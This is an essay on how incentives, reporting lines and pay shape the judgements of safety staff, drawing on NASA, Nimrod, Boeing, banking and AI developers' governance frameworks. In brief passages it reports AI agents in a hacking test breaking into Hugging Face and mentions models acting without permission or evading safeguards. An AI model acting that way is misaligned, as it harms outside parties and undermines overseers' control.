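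### Definitions that widen as threats become rare

Korean clinics earned money from what they found. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) shows that people with nothing to gain can also keep finding threats as real ones disappear.

In the simplest of their seven experiments, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue side of the range. For some students this share later fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had previously called purple. Students who kept seeing the same mixture didn't change their judgements.

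The researchers then tried to make the effect go away. They told some people that blue dots would definitely become rarer. They told others to be consistent, and paid some of them for it. They also cut the number of blue dots suddenly instead of gradually. The effect appeared every time. When they made blue dots more common, people became stricter about what counted as blue.

The same thing happened with judgements closer to those of a safety team. In one experiment, participants judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, they started to judge milder faces as threatening. In another, participants reviewed 240 proposals for scientific studies as an ethics board would. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

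A safety team that has fixed the worst faults in a company's models may likewise start to grade small faults as serious, and sincerely report that the danger is as great as ever. Removing the staff's shares or bonuses wouldn't prevent this. But the experiments lasted one sitting and used volunteers, and trained staff who apply written definitions may shift their standards less.

Telling people whether they were right changes the result. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had 51 people judge whether dots were blue while the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people widened their idea of blue, as before. When they were told after each dot whether they were right, they narrowed it.

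Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "yes" less often and compensate by saying it more readily, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. Both groups' ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the shift was in their cut-off for saying "yes".

Feedback can replace false alarms with misses. In an experiment with simulated airport X-rays, people missed many more guns and knives when weapons appeared in 2% of bags than when they appeared in 50%. Safety staff often work without feedback, because nobody learns what would have happened if the company had ignored a warning. But a team that hears about each of its false alarms and never about its misses could become too reluctant to raise warnings. It needs to hear about both, and a board can arrange this by planting known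 faults in the material the team checks.

### Ethics review and safety paperwork

Real ethics boards have also widened their scope. American universities built up their review boards in the 1970s after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The boards later began reviewing interviews, surveys and oral histories, where the risk of serious injury is small. C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues criticised this as "mission creep" in *Science* in 2006, complaining that boards spent much of their effort on documents and procedures and had less left for hard ethical questions.

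Levari's mock ethics board offers one explanation, but Gunsalus and colleagues attribute much of the problem to fear. A university can lose research funding if regulators find its records incomplete, but it loses little by making a historian fill in another form. The same imbalance in blame leads an assessor to warn at a very low probability, and it would affect even a board of volunteers with no budget to gain.

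Outside regulators eventually reversed some of the boards' growth. Federal rules that took effect in 2019 excluded oral history and journalism from the definition of research and dropped the yearly re-review of many low-risk studies. A university that wants to know whether its remaining reviews protect anyone would have to record harm to the people studied, because the number of changes its board demands measures only how busy the board is.

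Workplace safety has a similar problem with paperwork. In 2018 the safety researchers Drew Rae, David Provan, Sidney Dekker and a colleague used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. Some is duplication, such as two forms that record the same hazard. Some comes from applying a rule written for one dangerous job to every job on the site, and some from instructions so detailed that workers stop reading them.

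Clutter accumulates because adding a rule is easier than removing one. After an accident, a manager can show concern by introducing a checklist. Anyone who later proposes dropping it takes the blame if another accident follows, even if the checklist never had any effect. Each rule also creates work for whoever checks compliance, and every missing signature becomes a finding that can justify more checking.

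Rae and Provan later distinguished safety work, which is what people do in the name of safety, from the safety of work, which is whether anyone gets hurt. Some safety work exists mainly to satisfy a regulator or reassure a customer. That can be a good enough reason to do it, but a company shouldn't count it as protection. This research is better at explaining how clutter builds up than at measuring how much there is, so a board has to test its own rules to find out what share of them are useless.

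### When a quiet year means success

The head of a safety unit can reasonably reply that accidents may be rare because of the unit's work. Cutting the unit because little has gone wrong would then be like cancelling a measles vaccination programme because there are no cases.

When disasters are rare, the record of past disasters can't settle whether a unit works. Suppose a unit halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without one is then 90% with the unit and 82% without it. Ten quiet years are only about 1.1 times as likely if the unit works, so they barely count as evidence in its favour, and they don't count against it.

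Smaller, more frequent events are more informative. A company may never see a catastrophe, but it can count how often a model acts without permission and how often the safeguards stop it. It can also stop using a checklist on a random half of its projects and compare how many faults reach customers from each half. This suits rules against common, minor faults. A company should not remove a safeguard against a disaster as an experiment, but it can stage an attack to see whether the safeguard works.

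Korea avoided much of this difficulty because thyroid cancer kills enough people each year for the deaths to be measured. A unit that works on AI catastrophes will depend on substitute measures. A board should ask the unit which measure it uses and why improving that measure should make a disaster less likely.

### AI safety teams that grew and shrank

The history of OpenAI's teams doesn't show the steady growth we would expect if more alarming findings led AI safety teams to grow. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune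 reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received what OpenAI had promised.

Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of highly advanced AI remained. In October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded the team that advised on its readiness for such systems when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. These cases fit the idea that a safety unit's growth depends on its employer's interests better than the idea that the unit grows by raising alarms. They also show that an announced budget is poor evidence of growth until someone checks what the team received.

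OpenAI moved some of the staff to other teams, so the end of a named team doesn't mean all its work ended. A rising headcount can also be misleading. If a safety team grows from 20 people to 40 while its company grows from 500 to 2,000, its share of the staff falls from 4% to 2%. Safety work has expanded elsewhere, including among outside evaluators, so one company's history isn't enough to judge the whole industry.

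Public incidents may affect a safety team's budget more than the team's own reports do. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An attack like this gives developers a commercial reason to spend more on safety and makes governments more likely to act, but the pressure to spend weakens as people forget the attack.

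A safety team that prevents visible trouble also removes the most persuasive argument for its budget, so a company that funds safety only after incidents will cut the team when its work is succeeding. A few people in the field even argue that work that only makes warning signs rarer could do harm, since a frightening but contained incident might lead to stronger rules. A board can partly address the budget problem by recording near misses and giving them weight when it sets the budget, so that the team's funding doesn't depend on a public failure.

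AI also differs from the Korean case because the danger may really be increasing. Developers keep releasing more capable models, and a rise in findings could come from the models, the search or both. A company can help separate these causes by keeping an old model and testing it again, whereas a doctor can't go back and examine last year's patients as they were.

Suppose a team found 40 problems in last year's model and 90 in this year's. It then tests last year's model again with its present staff, tools and definitions, for as many hours as it spent on this year's, and finds 70. Of the 50 extra problems, 30 come from a better or broader search and 20 from the new model. By this measure, the danger has grown by 29%, from 70 to 90, instead of the 125% calculated from the original counts.

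### What to check before approving more posts

A board should ask how many hours of search produced the findings before it approves new posts. If findings doubled because hours doubled, the increase is little evidence of a change in danger. Better tools can also raise findings per hour, so the planted faults are useful for estimating what share of the real problems a team finds. If a team found 50 problems last year and caught 25% of the planted faults, it probably found about a quarter of the real problems, so there were about 200. If it finds 100 this year and catches 50%, there are still about 200. The estimate holds only if the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones.

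The company should write down a severity scale, with an example for each grade, before the search begins. People may still come to interpret the scale differently over time. To detect this, someone outside the team can add 20 old cases to each year's work without marking them as old. If the team rated five of them serious three years ago and rates eleven of them serious now, its threshold for "serious" has dropped.

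Someone other than the unit should measure the outcomes. Korea's death records came from the national statistics office, which earned nothing from scans. An AI company could use customer complaints, reports from security firms or incidents that other companies disclose. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, so OpenAI's internal findings alone would have been incomplete that week.

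Rules and jobs can have expiry dates. A new checklist might lapse after two years unless its owner shows what it caught, or what it would catch in a staged test. This moves the burden of proof from the person who wants to remove a rule to the person who wants to keep it. A safeguard against a rare disaster should only have to pass the staged test, because it may go decades without catching anything. The board can let a temporary job end when its task does, but it shouldn't make every safety job temporary, because staff who need renewal each year have a reason to produce findings or to please whoever renews them.

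The unit's budget should depend on how much there is to check. For example, a company might pay for 400 hours of testing per major model and keep that figure fixed for three years. The unit then gains nothing by splitting one problem into five or by grading a minor fault as serious. But it also gains nothing by searching hard, so the board still needs to plant faults to test whether it does.

A fixed budget could leave the unit short of money if it discovers something new and serious. The company can hold a reserve for such cases and have someone outside the unit release it after reproducing the result. One confirmed way for a model to evade its safeguards could justify hiring ten more testers, even though 300 minor faults might not justify hiring any.

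## Deciding whom safety staff report to: lessons from engineering

A company has to decide whether its safety assessors report to managers inside the project they assess or outside it. This reporting line determines who sets their tasks, budget, pay and promotion. Assessors inside the project see raw test results and hear about faults early, but the project's manager can cut their budget or block their promotion. Assessors outside it are freer to object, but they see less and may learn of a problem only after the project team has decided how to describe it.

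Suppose a project has 100 serious faults. Its own safety staff find 80 but feel able to report only half of them, so the board learns of 40. Outsiders find only 50 but report 90% of them, so the board learns of 45. If the outsiders could read the insiders' records and question them freely, they might learn of all 80 faults and report 72. A company therefore gains more from reviewers who have both access and independence than from reviewers who have only one. In the engineering cases below, the safety staff often had neither access nor independence.

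### NASA's safety staff before Challenger

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals (O-rings) in a joint of one booster rocket had failed, letting hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, its members realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the conference call that NASA managers held the night before the launch with Thiokol, the company that made the boosters.

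The reporting lines explain part of this silence. At the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality answered to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle's hardware. At the Kennedy launch site, most safety staff answered to supervisors whose job was to get the shuttle ready to fly. At headquarters, only two of the chief engineer's 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

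These staff missed a trend that was easy to see. In the first nine flights, engineers found only one problem with the O-rings in the joints between booster segments. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the missions had such problems. Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality at Marshall, later said his staff had the data and that, when properly assembled, it "just jumps off the page at you".

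The trend began around the time technicians doubled the pressure they used to check the joints for leaks. The higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. Yet when Jesse Moore, the official in charge of shuttle flights, asked about the damage in 1985, project managers told him that higher pressure would reduce it. The commission did not think they had deceived him on purpose. The managers also kept describing the joint in their paperwork as having a reliable backup seal, more than two years after NASA had formally decided that it didn't.

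Moving the safety staff out of Marshall would not have fixed all of these problems. The safety engineers at the Johnson centre, which ran the shuttle programme, were independent of Marshall but lacked expertise in its hardware. In 1983 Johnson's director of safety proposed a change, which he said would streamline the system, that ended Marshall's duty to report flight safety problems and trends to the programme's managers. Congress had set up an outside advisory panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but the commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the booster joints.

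### The same fault in 2003

The commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA, headed by an official who would report to the agency's administrator. NASA opened the office in July 1986. But its head did not get direct authority, and safety staff at the centres still depended on the programmes for money, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). In 1990 government auditors warned that these staff got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee, but NASA did not change the funding.

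The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts aboard. The board that investigated the accident found that shuttle managers in effect bought safety work from NASA's centres, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received. Programmes, the board wrote, came to "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". One division chief at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at the same time, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

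Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. NASA also wanted to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent employees a screensaver that counted down to that date. When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers refused, so the engineers had to prove without pictures that the damage was dangerous.

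Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the decisive discussion before the Challenger launch in 1986. In 2003, they were in all the main groups that discussed the foam strike on Columbia, but the accident investigation board found them "largely silent". Attending was of little use because they lacked the engineers and computing to do detailed analysis themselves, so they could either accept the programme's conclusions or argue against people who knew more.

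The board wanted an independent engineering authority to set the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to grant exceptions. One of its models was the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The programme's project managers control cost and schedule but can't waive a technical requirement, and its director serves for at least eight years. The same engineers are responsible for the technical requirements and for safety, so the people who can refuse a request also understand the reactor.

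Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The board gives a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Independent checking may explain some of this difference, but so may the choice of rockets and the money spent on them.

NASA conceded in its response, *Organizational Structure*, that its safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. It created new engineering capacity outside the programme. BTW Media reports that an independent group judged NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. Another large piece of foam broke off during that flight, in July 2005, and NASA paused flights again for a redesign.

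The shuttle then flew until 2011 without another fatal accident, but this is only weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, counting Columbia's last. At that rate, the chance of completing the remaining 22 flights safely was about 68%. NASA had also completed 87 successful flights between the two disasters, under the arrangements that the board condemned.

### The Nimrod safety case

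On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was that fuel overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* (2009), the official review, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, based on a list of its hazards and what the operator has done about each.

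Three bodies shared the work on the safety case. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had fitted the duct and the refuelling equipment, analysed the hazards. A project team at the Ministry of Defence, the customer, completed the analysis and approved it. QinetiQ, a technology company, acted as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

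BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The hazard from the hot duct was among these. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge, and the team later rated the fire risk from the duct as "tolerable". QinetiQ's staff approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

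QinetiQ was outside the project team, but its staff had neither read the evidence nor asked hard questions about it. Formal independence gave them no reason to check the evidence properly. The Independent points out that the company had also been part of the ministry before it was privatised.

Incentives inside the ministry had the same effect. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the full review, a former senior officer recalls that in the late 1990s "you had to be on top of airworthiness". By 2004, he says, an officer who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of the budget instead. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Along the way, the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the Royal Air Force, let full airworthiness audits lapse and removed a layer of senior officers above the Nimrod team, whose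 leader said he felt "abandoned".

In 1998 a review team warned the Ministry of Defence that falling resources and rising demands threatened the safety of its Nimrod aircraft. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The team was independent enough to give this warning, but nobody was required to respond to it.

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) by the UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA). The main reform is the MAA, which opened on 1 April 2010 as a regulator separate from the teams that buy and maintain aircraft. The air force had retired the last of this version of the Nimrod the day before, so the MAA never had to judge the aircraft that prompted its creation. A better test of the reform would be whether MAA staff have stopped flights that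 a project team wanted to continue, and whether later evidence supported those decisions.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it lets some Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. These employees have a duty to report honestly to the FAA, but Boeing pays and promotes them.

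Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused flight control software to push their noses down. Investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to react to the software in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency.

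The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. In it, 39% of employees in this role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA questioned 32 of them in 2021, and about a third described similar problems. Neither survey shows how often the pressure changed a finding, and 32 people are too few to show whether the pressure had eased.

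Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people who do this work and by banning interference with them. Boeing also moved them under separate managers. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that the new structure reduced opportunities for interference. But the panel thought that Boeing managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the ranking used to decide who is laid off first, which they still controlled.

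The pressure also continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that, in one case, a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA had found that a 737 MAX didn't meet the standards, and that a colleague had pressed them to approve it anyway so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's authority to certify its own work for three years from June 2025. Later that year it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. This alternation could produce better evidence than the surveys. If, for example, FAA inspectors found eight faults per aircraft in their weeks and Boeing's staff found three in theirs, differences between the aircraft would be unlikely to explain the gap.

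### When the safety unit wins instead

In all three cases, the employer's interests prevailed over the safety unit's. Niskanen's theory of bureaus predicts that NASA's safety staff would have publicised the O-ring trend and asked for more money. Instead, Marshall had fewer safety staff as the number of flights rose, because NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" and thought routine flights needed less checking. The same managers would have had to pay for both the extra safety work and the delays it caused.

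A unit's own interests are more likely to sway its risk assessments when the burden of a false alarm falls on someone else. Taxpayers would have paid for the extra missiles that the US Air Force wanted, Korean patients paid for the thyroid scans, and researchers fill in the extra forms that university ethics boards demand.

A typical safety team at an AI company is closer to NASA's position. It could move towards the ethics board's if the company gave it a guaranteed budget and an absolute veto over releases, and blamed it only for the dangers it missed. It would then be in the staff's own interest to block a model at the slightest doubt.

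In 2002 a task force suggested that an independent safety body should hold one of three "keys" needed to launch a shuttle. Vetoes like this also block some safe launches. Suppose three keyholders each block half of all dangerous launches and 5% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently. Together they would stop about 88% of the dangerous launches and 14% of the safe ones. If all three believe that foam is harmless, the extra keys add much less protection.

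A company can limit the drawbacks of having safety staff report outside the project by giving them a temporary veto. For example, the head of safety could hold back a model for 14 days, after which the board would have to decide and give its reasons in writing. Safety staff could still work alongside the developers every day and have insiders' access, as long as someone outside the project, rather than its manager, set their pay, budget and promotion.

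### Who decides at AI developers

AI companies still do much of the safety testing of their models internally, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). Three developers have published rules on who acts on the results. The table draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025. All three companies have since revised these rules or said they would, so a director should check each answer in the table against the latest version.

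| | Who appoints the safety body | Who decides, and who can overrule | Who hears dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive | The group advises; the chief executive or a delegate decides; the board can reverse the decision | Staff can use the company's policy on raising concerns |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | The company designates a member of staff | The chief executive and the officer decide, and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The officer, who accepts anonymous reports; directors, if the complaint is about the officer |
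| Google DeepMind: safety councils | Not stated | The councils approve plans for handling dangerous abilities; no route of appeal stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's chief executive can also decide without waiting for the group's advice. The main check is the board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who works at a university. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a release. NASA's safety staff never had that much power, but the committee can use it only if someone tells its members about a problem in time.

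Anthropic's officer takes part in the decision itself, which gives the safety side more authority. But in October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief scientist. He knows the models well, but he also helps run the company and presumably has a lot of money in its shares. An employee who thinks the officer has misjudged a risk would normally have to tell the officer. Letting that employee go straight to a director, even when the complaint isn't about misconduct, would be an easy improvement.

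At Google DeepMind, senior insiders, including co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, have led the councils. These leaders have the knowledge and rank to stop a project. Since the framework leaves out who appoints council members and who can overrule them, an outsider can't tell how binding a council's refusal would be.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A board committee is at least outside the project's reporting line. How much it achieves will depend on who picks its members, whether it can stop a release, and whether it has staff to investigate.

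Even a powerful committee can fail if it sees only summaries. Engineers briefed colleagues for 40 minutes on the damage to Columbia, but the subject got only three minutes when it reached the managers in charge of the mission. One briefing slide mentioned only at the bottom that the foam that hit the shuttle was hundreds of times larger than anything in the data behind the analysis. A board committee should therefore receive the assessors' own report, with any dissent in the dissenters' words, as well as the executives' summary.

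Leaders of the Navy's reactor programme go further and examine a proposal harder themselves when nobody offers a minority opinion. Similarly, when nobody has objected to a release, a committee at an AI company could ask one member of the safety team to write two pages on why the release might be a mistake.

### An audit unit that answers to the board

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI developers should copy an arrangement that large firms use. The people who build and run the product are the first line of defence against risk. Risk and safety staff are the second, and internal auditors are the third. The auditors work for the company but report to the board rather than its executives.

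Internal auditors check whether the company's methods for finding and controlling danger work, rather than estimating the danger again. In an AI company, they might compare a risk report with the raw test results, look for planned tests that nobody ran, and find out what happened to a researcher's objection. Schuett thinks the auditors could find weak practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and offer whistleblowers someone to talk to outside the management chain.

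Auditors with these powers could have caught several of the failures above without being experts on rockets or aircraft. Anyone who compared two NASA documents could have seen that they were inconsistent about the backup seal. An auditor who asked for the list of open hazards on the Nimrod would have seen how much work remained, and could have asked QinetiQ's staff which reports they had read.

If 10% of the claims in a risk report don't match the records behind them, an auditor who traces 20 claims at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If only 2% don't match, the chance falls to 33%. Random checks are therefore good at exposing sloppy work but can easily miss a single decisive error, so the auditor should also trace every claim the release depends on.

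Schuett presents internal audit as an obvious first step that may not be enough. An auditor can confirm that a team followed its test plan without noticing that the plan left out the most dangerous use of the model. An auditor would have struggled to challenge NASA's beliefs about foam, since the paperwork matched what nearly everyone thought. A company could add a technical specialist to the audit team for a few months, though someone borrowed from the safety team shouldn't review their own work.

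Audit could also turn into the kind of box-ticking that ruined the Nimrod safety case. Managers might write better records but run the same poor tests, and the board might relax because the auditors found everything in order. Auditors can guard against this by rerunning a few tests themselves instead of only reading about them.

Internal auditors are employees too, and may own shares. The board, not the chief executive, should hire and dismiss the head of audit, set the unit's budget and meet its staff without executives in the room. This doesn't help if the directors want the release to go ahead whatever the auditors find. In that case, an outside auditor is more useful, provided the company doesn't control the auditor's fee or access.

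## Setting pay, promotion and job security

A company can give its safety staff an independent reporting line and still pay them in shares that lose value when the staff delay a release. Banks faced a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Traders earned large bonuses on short-term profits, and anyone whose pay depended on the same profits had little reason to restrain the traders.

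### How regulators want banks to pay their risk staff

Financial regulators use the term "control functions" for risk management, compliance and internal audit staff. In 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, a group of national and international financial authorities that soon became the Financial Stability Board, published *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. Under these principles, a bank must pay control staff independently of the business they oversee, and managers in that business should have no influence over the amount. They also warn against paying control staff too little, because the bank would then get weaker candidates with less authority.

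The FSB treated risk-takers differently in its standards of September 2009. It wanted banks to hold back part of these employees' pay for several years, and to cancel some of it if the bank or their line of business did badly. This suits a trader whose losses may take years to appear. However, a risk officer paid this way could lose money by stopping a profitable but dangerous trade.

European law makes the separation binding. Article 92 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive (*Title VII Prudential Supervision*) requires banks to pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of the results of the business they check. A board committee directly oversees the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on sound remuneration policies under CRD*, which remain in force, give more detail.

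An AI company could copy much of this. It could base an evaluator's bonus on finishing the planned tests and keeping records that others can check, not on whether the model launched on time. But the banking rule separates pay from the business area that the staff check, which is easier in a bank with dozens of business areas. Much of an AI developer's value depends on its next model, so an evaluator who owns shares in the company has a financial stake in the model they assess.

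### Do banks with stronger risk officers lose less?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the country's bank assets at the end of 2007. They scored each group's risk function every year from 1994 to 2009 on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive of the company
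- whether the officer was one of its five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined the six into an index and compared it with tail risk, defined as a bank's average share price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in the two crisis years that followed, as well as fewer bad loans and better returns. A rise of one standard deviation in the index (roughly a typical difference between banks) went with 10.6% lower tail risk. Over 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the method. Even a 13.2% reduction would only lower the average loss on the worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

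The link might not be causal, because a cautious bank may both appoint a strong risk officer and make safer loans. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Some banks therefore seem to have been consistently more willing to take risks.

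Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for lasting differences of this kind by comparing each bank with itself over time, and the link remained. A bank's appetite for risk can also change, so they tried to isolate changes in the index that came from outside the bank. They predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. A higher predicted index also went with lower tail risk. They conclude that changes in appetite can't explain the whole result, though they think they explain part of it.

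The study is much less informative about pay. Banks had to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was one of them in 20.5% of cases. When a bank had a risk officer outside this group, the researchers assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth executive. Banks that paid their risk officers more, relative to the chief executive, had lower tail risk. But when a bank raised that relative pay, its tail risk didn't detectably fall. The pay figures for risk officers also left out shares and options, so the study can't show whether cash works better than shares.

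The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later allowed a cleaner test of cause and effect. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. They also compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. The committees had no measurable effect on risk. One comparison gave weak evidence that a chief risk officer increased risk, and the other showed no effect.

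The two studies are compatible, because one measured how much standing the risk function had and the other measured whether the posts existed. A bank can satisfy the law by appointing a risk officer who has no influence. Banks did write more about risk, using the word in their annual filings 170 times on average in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. An AI company shouldn't expect its models to become safer just because it creates the post of chief safety officer.

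### Cash or shares for people who judge AI risk

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, proposed that AI companies pay their risk evaluators in cash. He argued that nearly everyone at these companies received a large part of their pay in shares, including the people whose job was to raise the alarm, and that those people could lose huge sums by doing so.

An evaluator might have $2 million in unvested shares, which the company will hand over only if the evaluator stays. If an alarm delays a release and the delay cuts the share price by 5%, the alarm costs the evaluator $100,000. If the company had instead promised $2 million in cash over the same period, the fall in the share price would cost the evaluator nothing.

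Shares give the evaluator some reason to prevent a disaster that could bankrupt the company, but this may not outweigh what the evaluator would lose from a delay. If a disaster would make the shares worthless and a delay would prevent it, the evaluator gains from the delay only when the chance of disaster is above 5%. At 1%, the expected loss from a disaster is $20,000, a fifth of what the delay would cost the evaluator. The public might find a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale unacceptable, but most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares.

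Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares removes this employer interest but leaves unit interest unchanged. Suppose the same alarm would also bring the evaluator's team ten new posts and the evaluator a promotion worth $30,000. An evaluator paid in shares would lose $70,000 overall by raising the alarm, while one paid in cash would gain $30,000. If a company switches to cash without changing how it promotes people, staff who warned too little could start to warn too much.

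One of three objections raised in replies to Scholl was that shares make an alarm more credible, because colleagues can see that the person raising it stands to lose money. Statements against interest are credible for the same reason, but the objection ignores the alarms that evaluators with shares don't raise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and evaluators with shares raise the alarm over 40 of the dangerous ones and 45 of the safe ones. About 47% of their alarms are right. If evaluators paid in cash caught 80 of the dangerous models, they could raise 90 false alarms and still be right just as often. The company would then get twice as many correct warnings, and each alarm would be as credible as before.

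Another objection was that separate pay could isolate evaluators. Colleagues may respect a costly decision more if it comes from someone who will share the cost, and may see an evaluator paid in cash as an outsider. One reply was that a company's response to a risk estimate shouldn't depend on how loyal the evaluator seems, and that its risk management is broken if it does. That is true, but at many companies the response does depend on this. The person who raised both objections still thought, on balance, that AI companies should pay evaluators in cash.

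The third objection was the expense. One commenter guessed that mid-level researchers at the large developers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares, so replacing the shares of 1,000 employees would take about $600 million a year in cash. But Scholl's proposal covers only the people who assess risk, and on the same figures, replacing the shares of 50 evaluators would take about $28 million a year. The company would also stop giving them those shares, so the change would cost its owners less than the extra cash.

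Paying evaluators in cash creates a harder problem when the share price soars. If it triples, colleagues who took $2 million in shares have $6 million, while the evaluator who took cash still has $2 million. Good evaluators may then leave for other teams, a danger the Financial Stability Forum saw in low pay for control staff. A company can't exactly match the gains of evaluators' colleagues without giving evaluators the same stake in the share price. It could instead link their pay to a fund split equally among, say, ten technology companies, including their employer. A 5% fall in the employer's shares would then cost an evaluator $10,000 on a $2 million holding, though the loss would be larger if the evaluator's warning lowered share prices across the industry.

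### What staff say about their own shares

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk, had to decide whether to accept shares in Anthropic when he joined the company to work on the character of Claude, its AI model. Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable accepting them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and could bias safety evaluations. He also wanted the money, partly to give away and partly for security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He decided to accept the shares for the time being, and to give them up if his role or his view of the risks changed.

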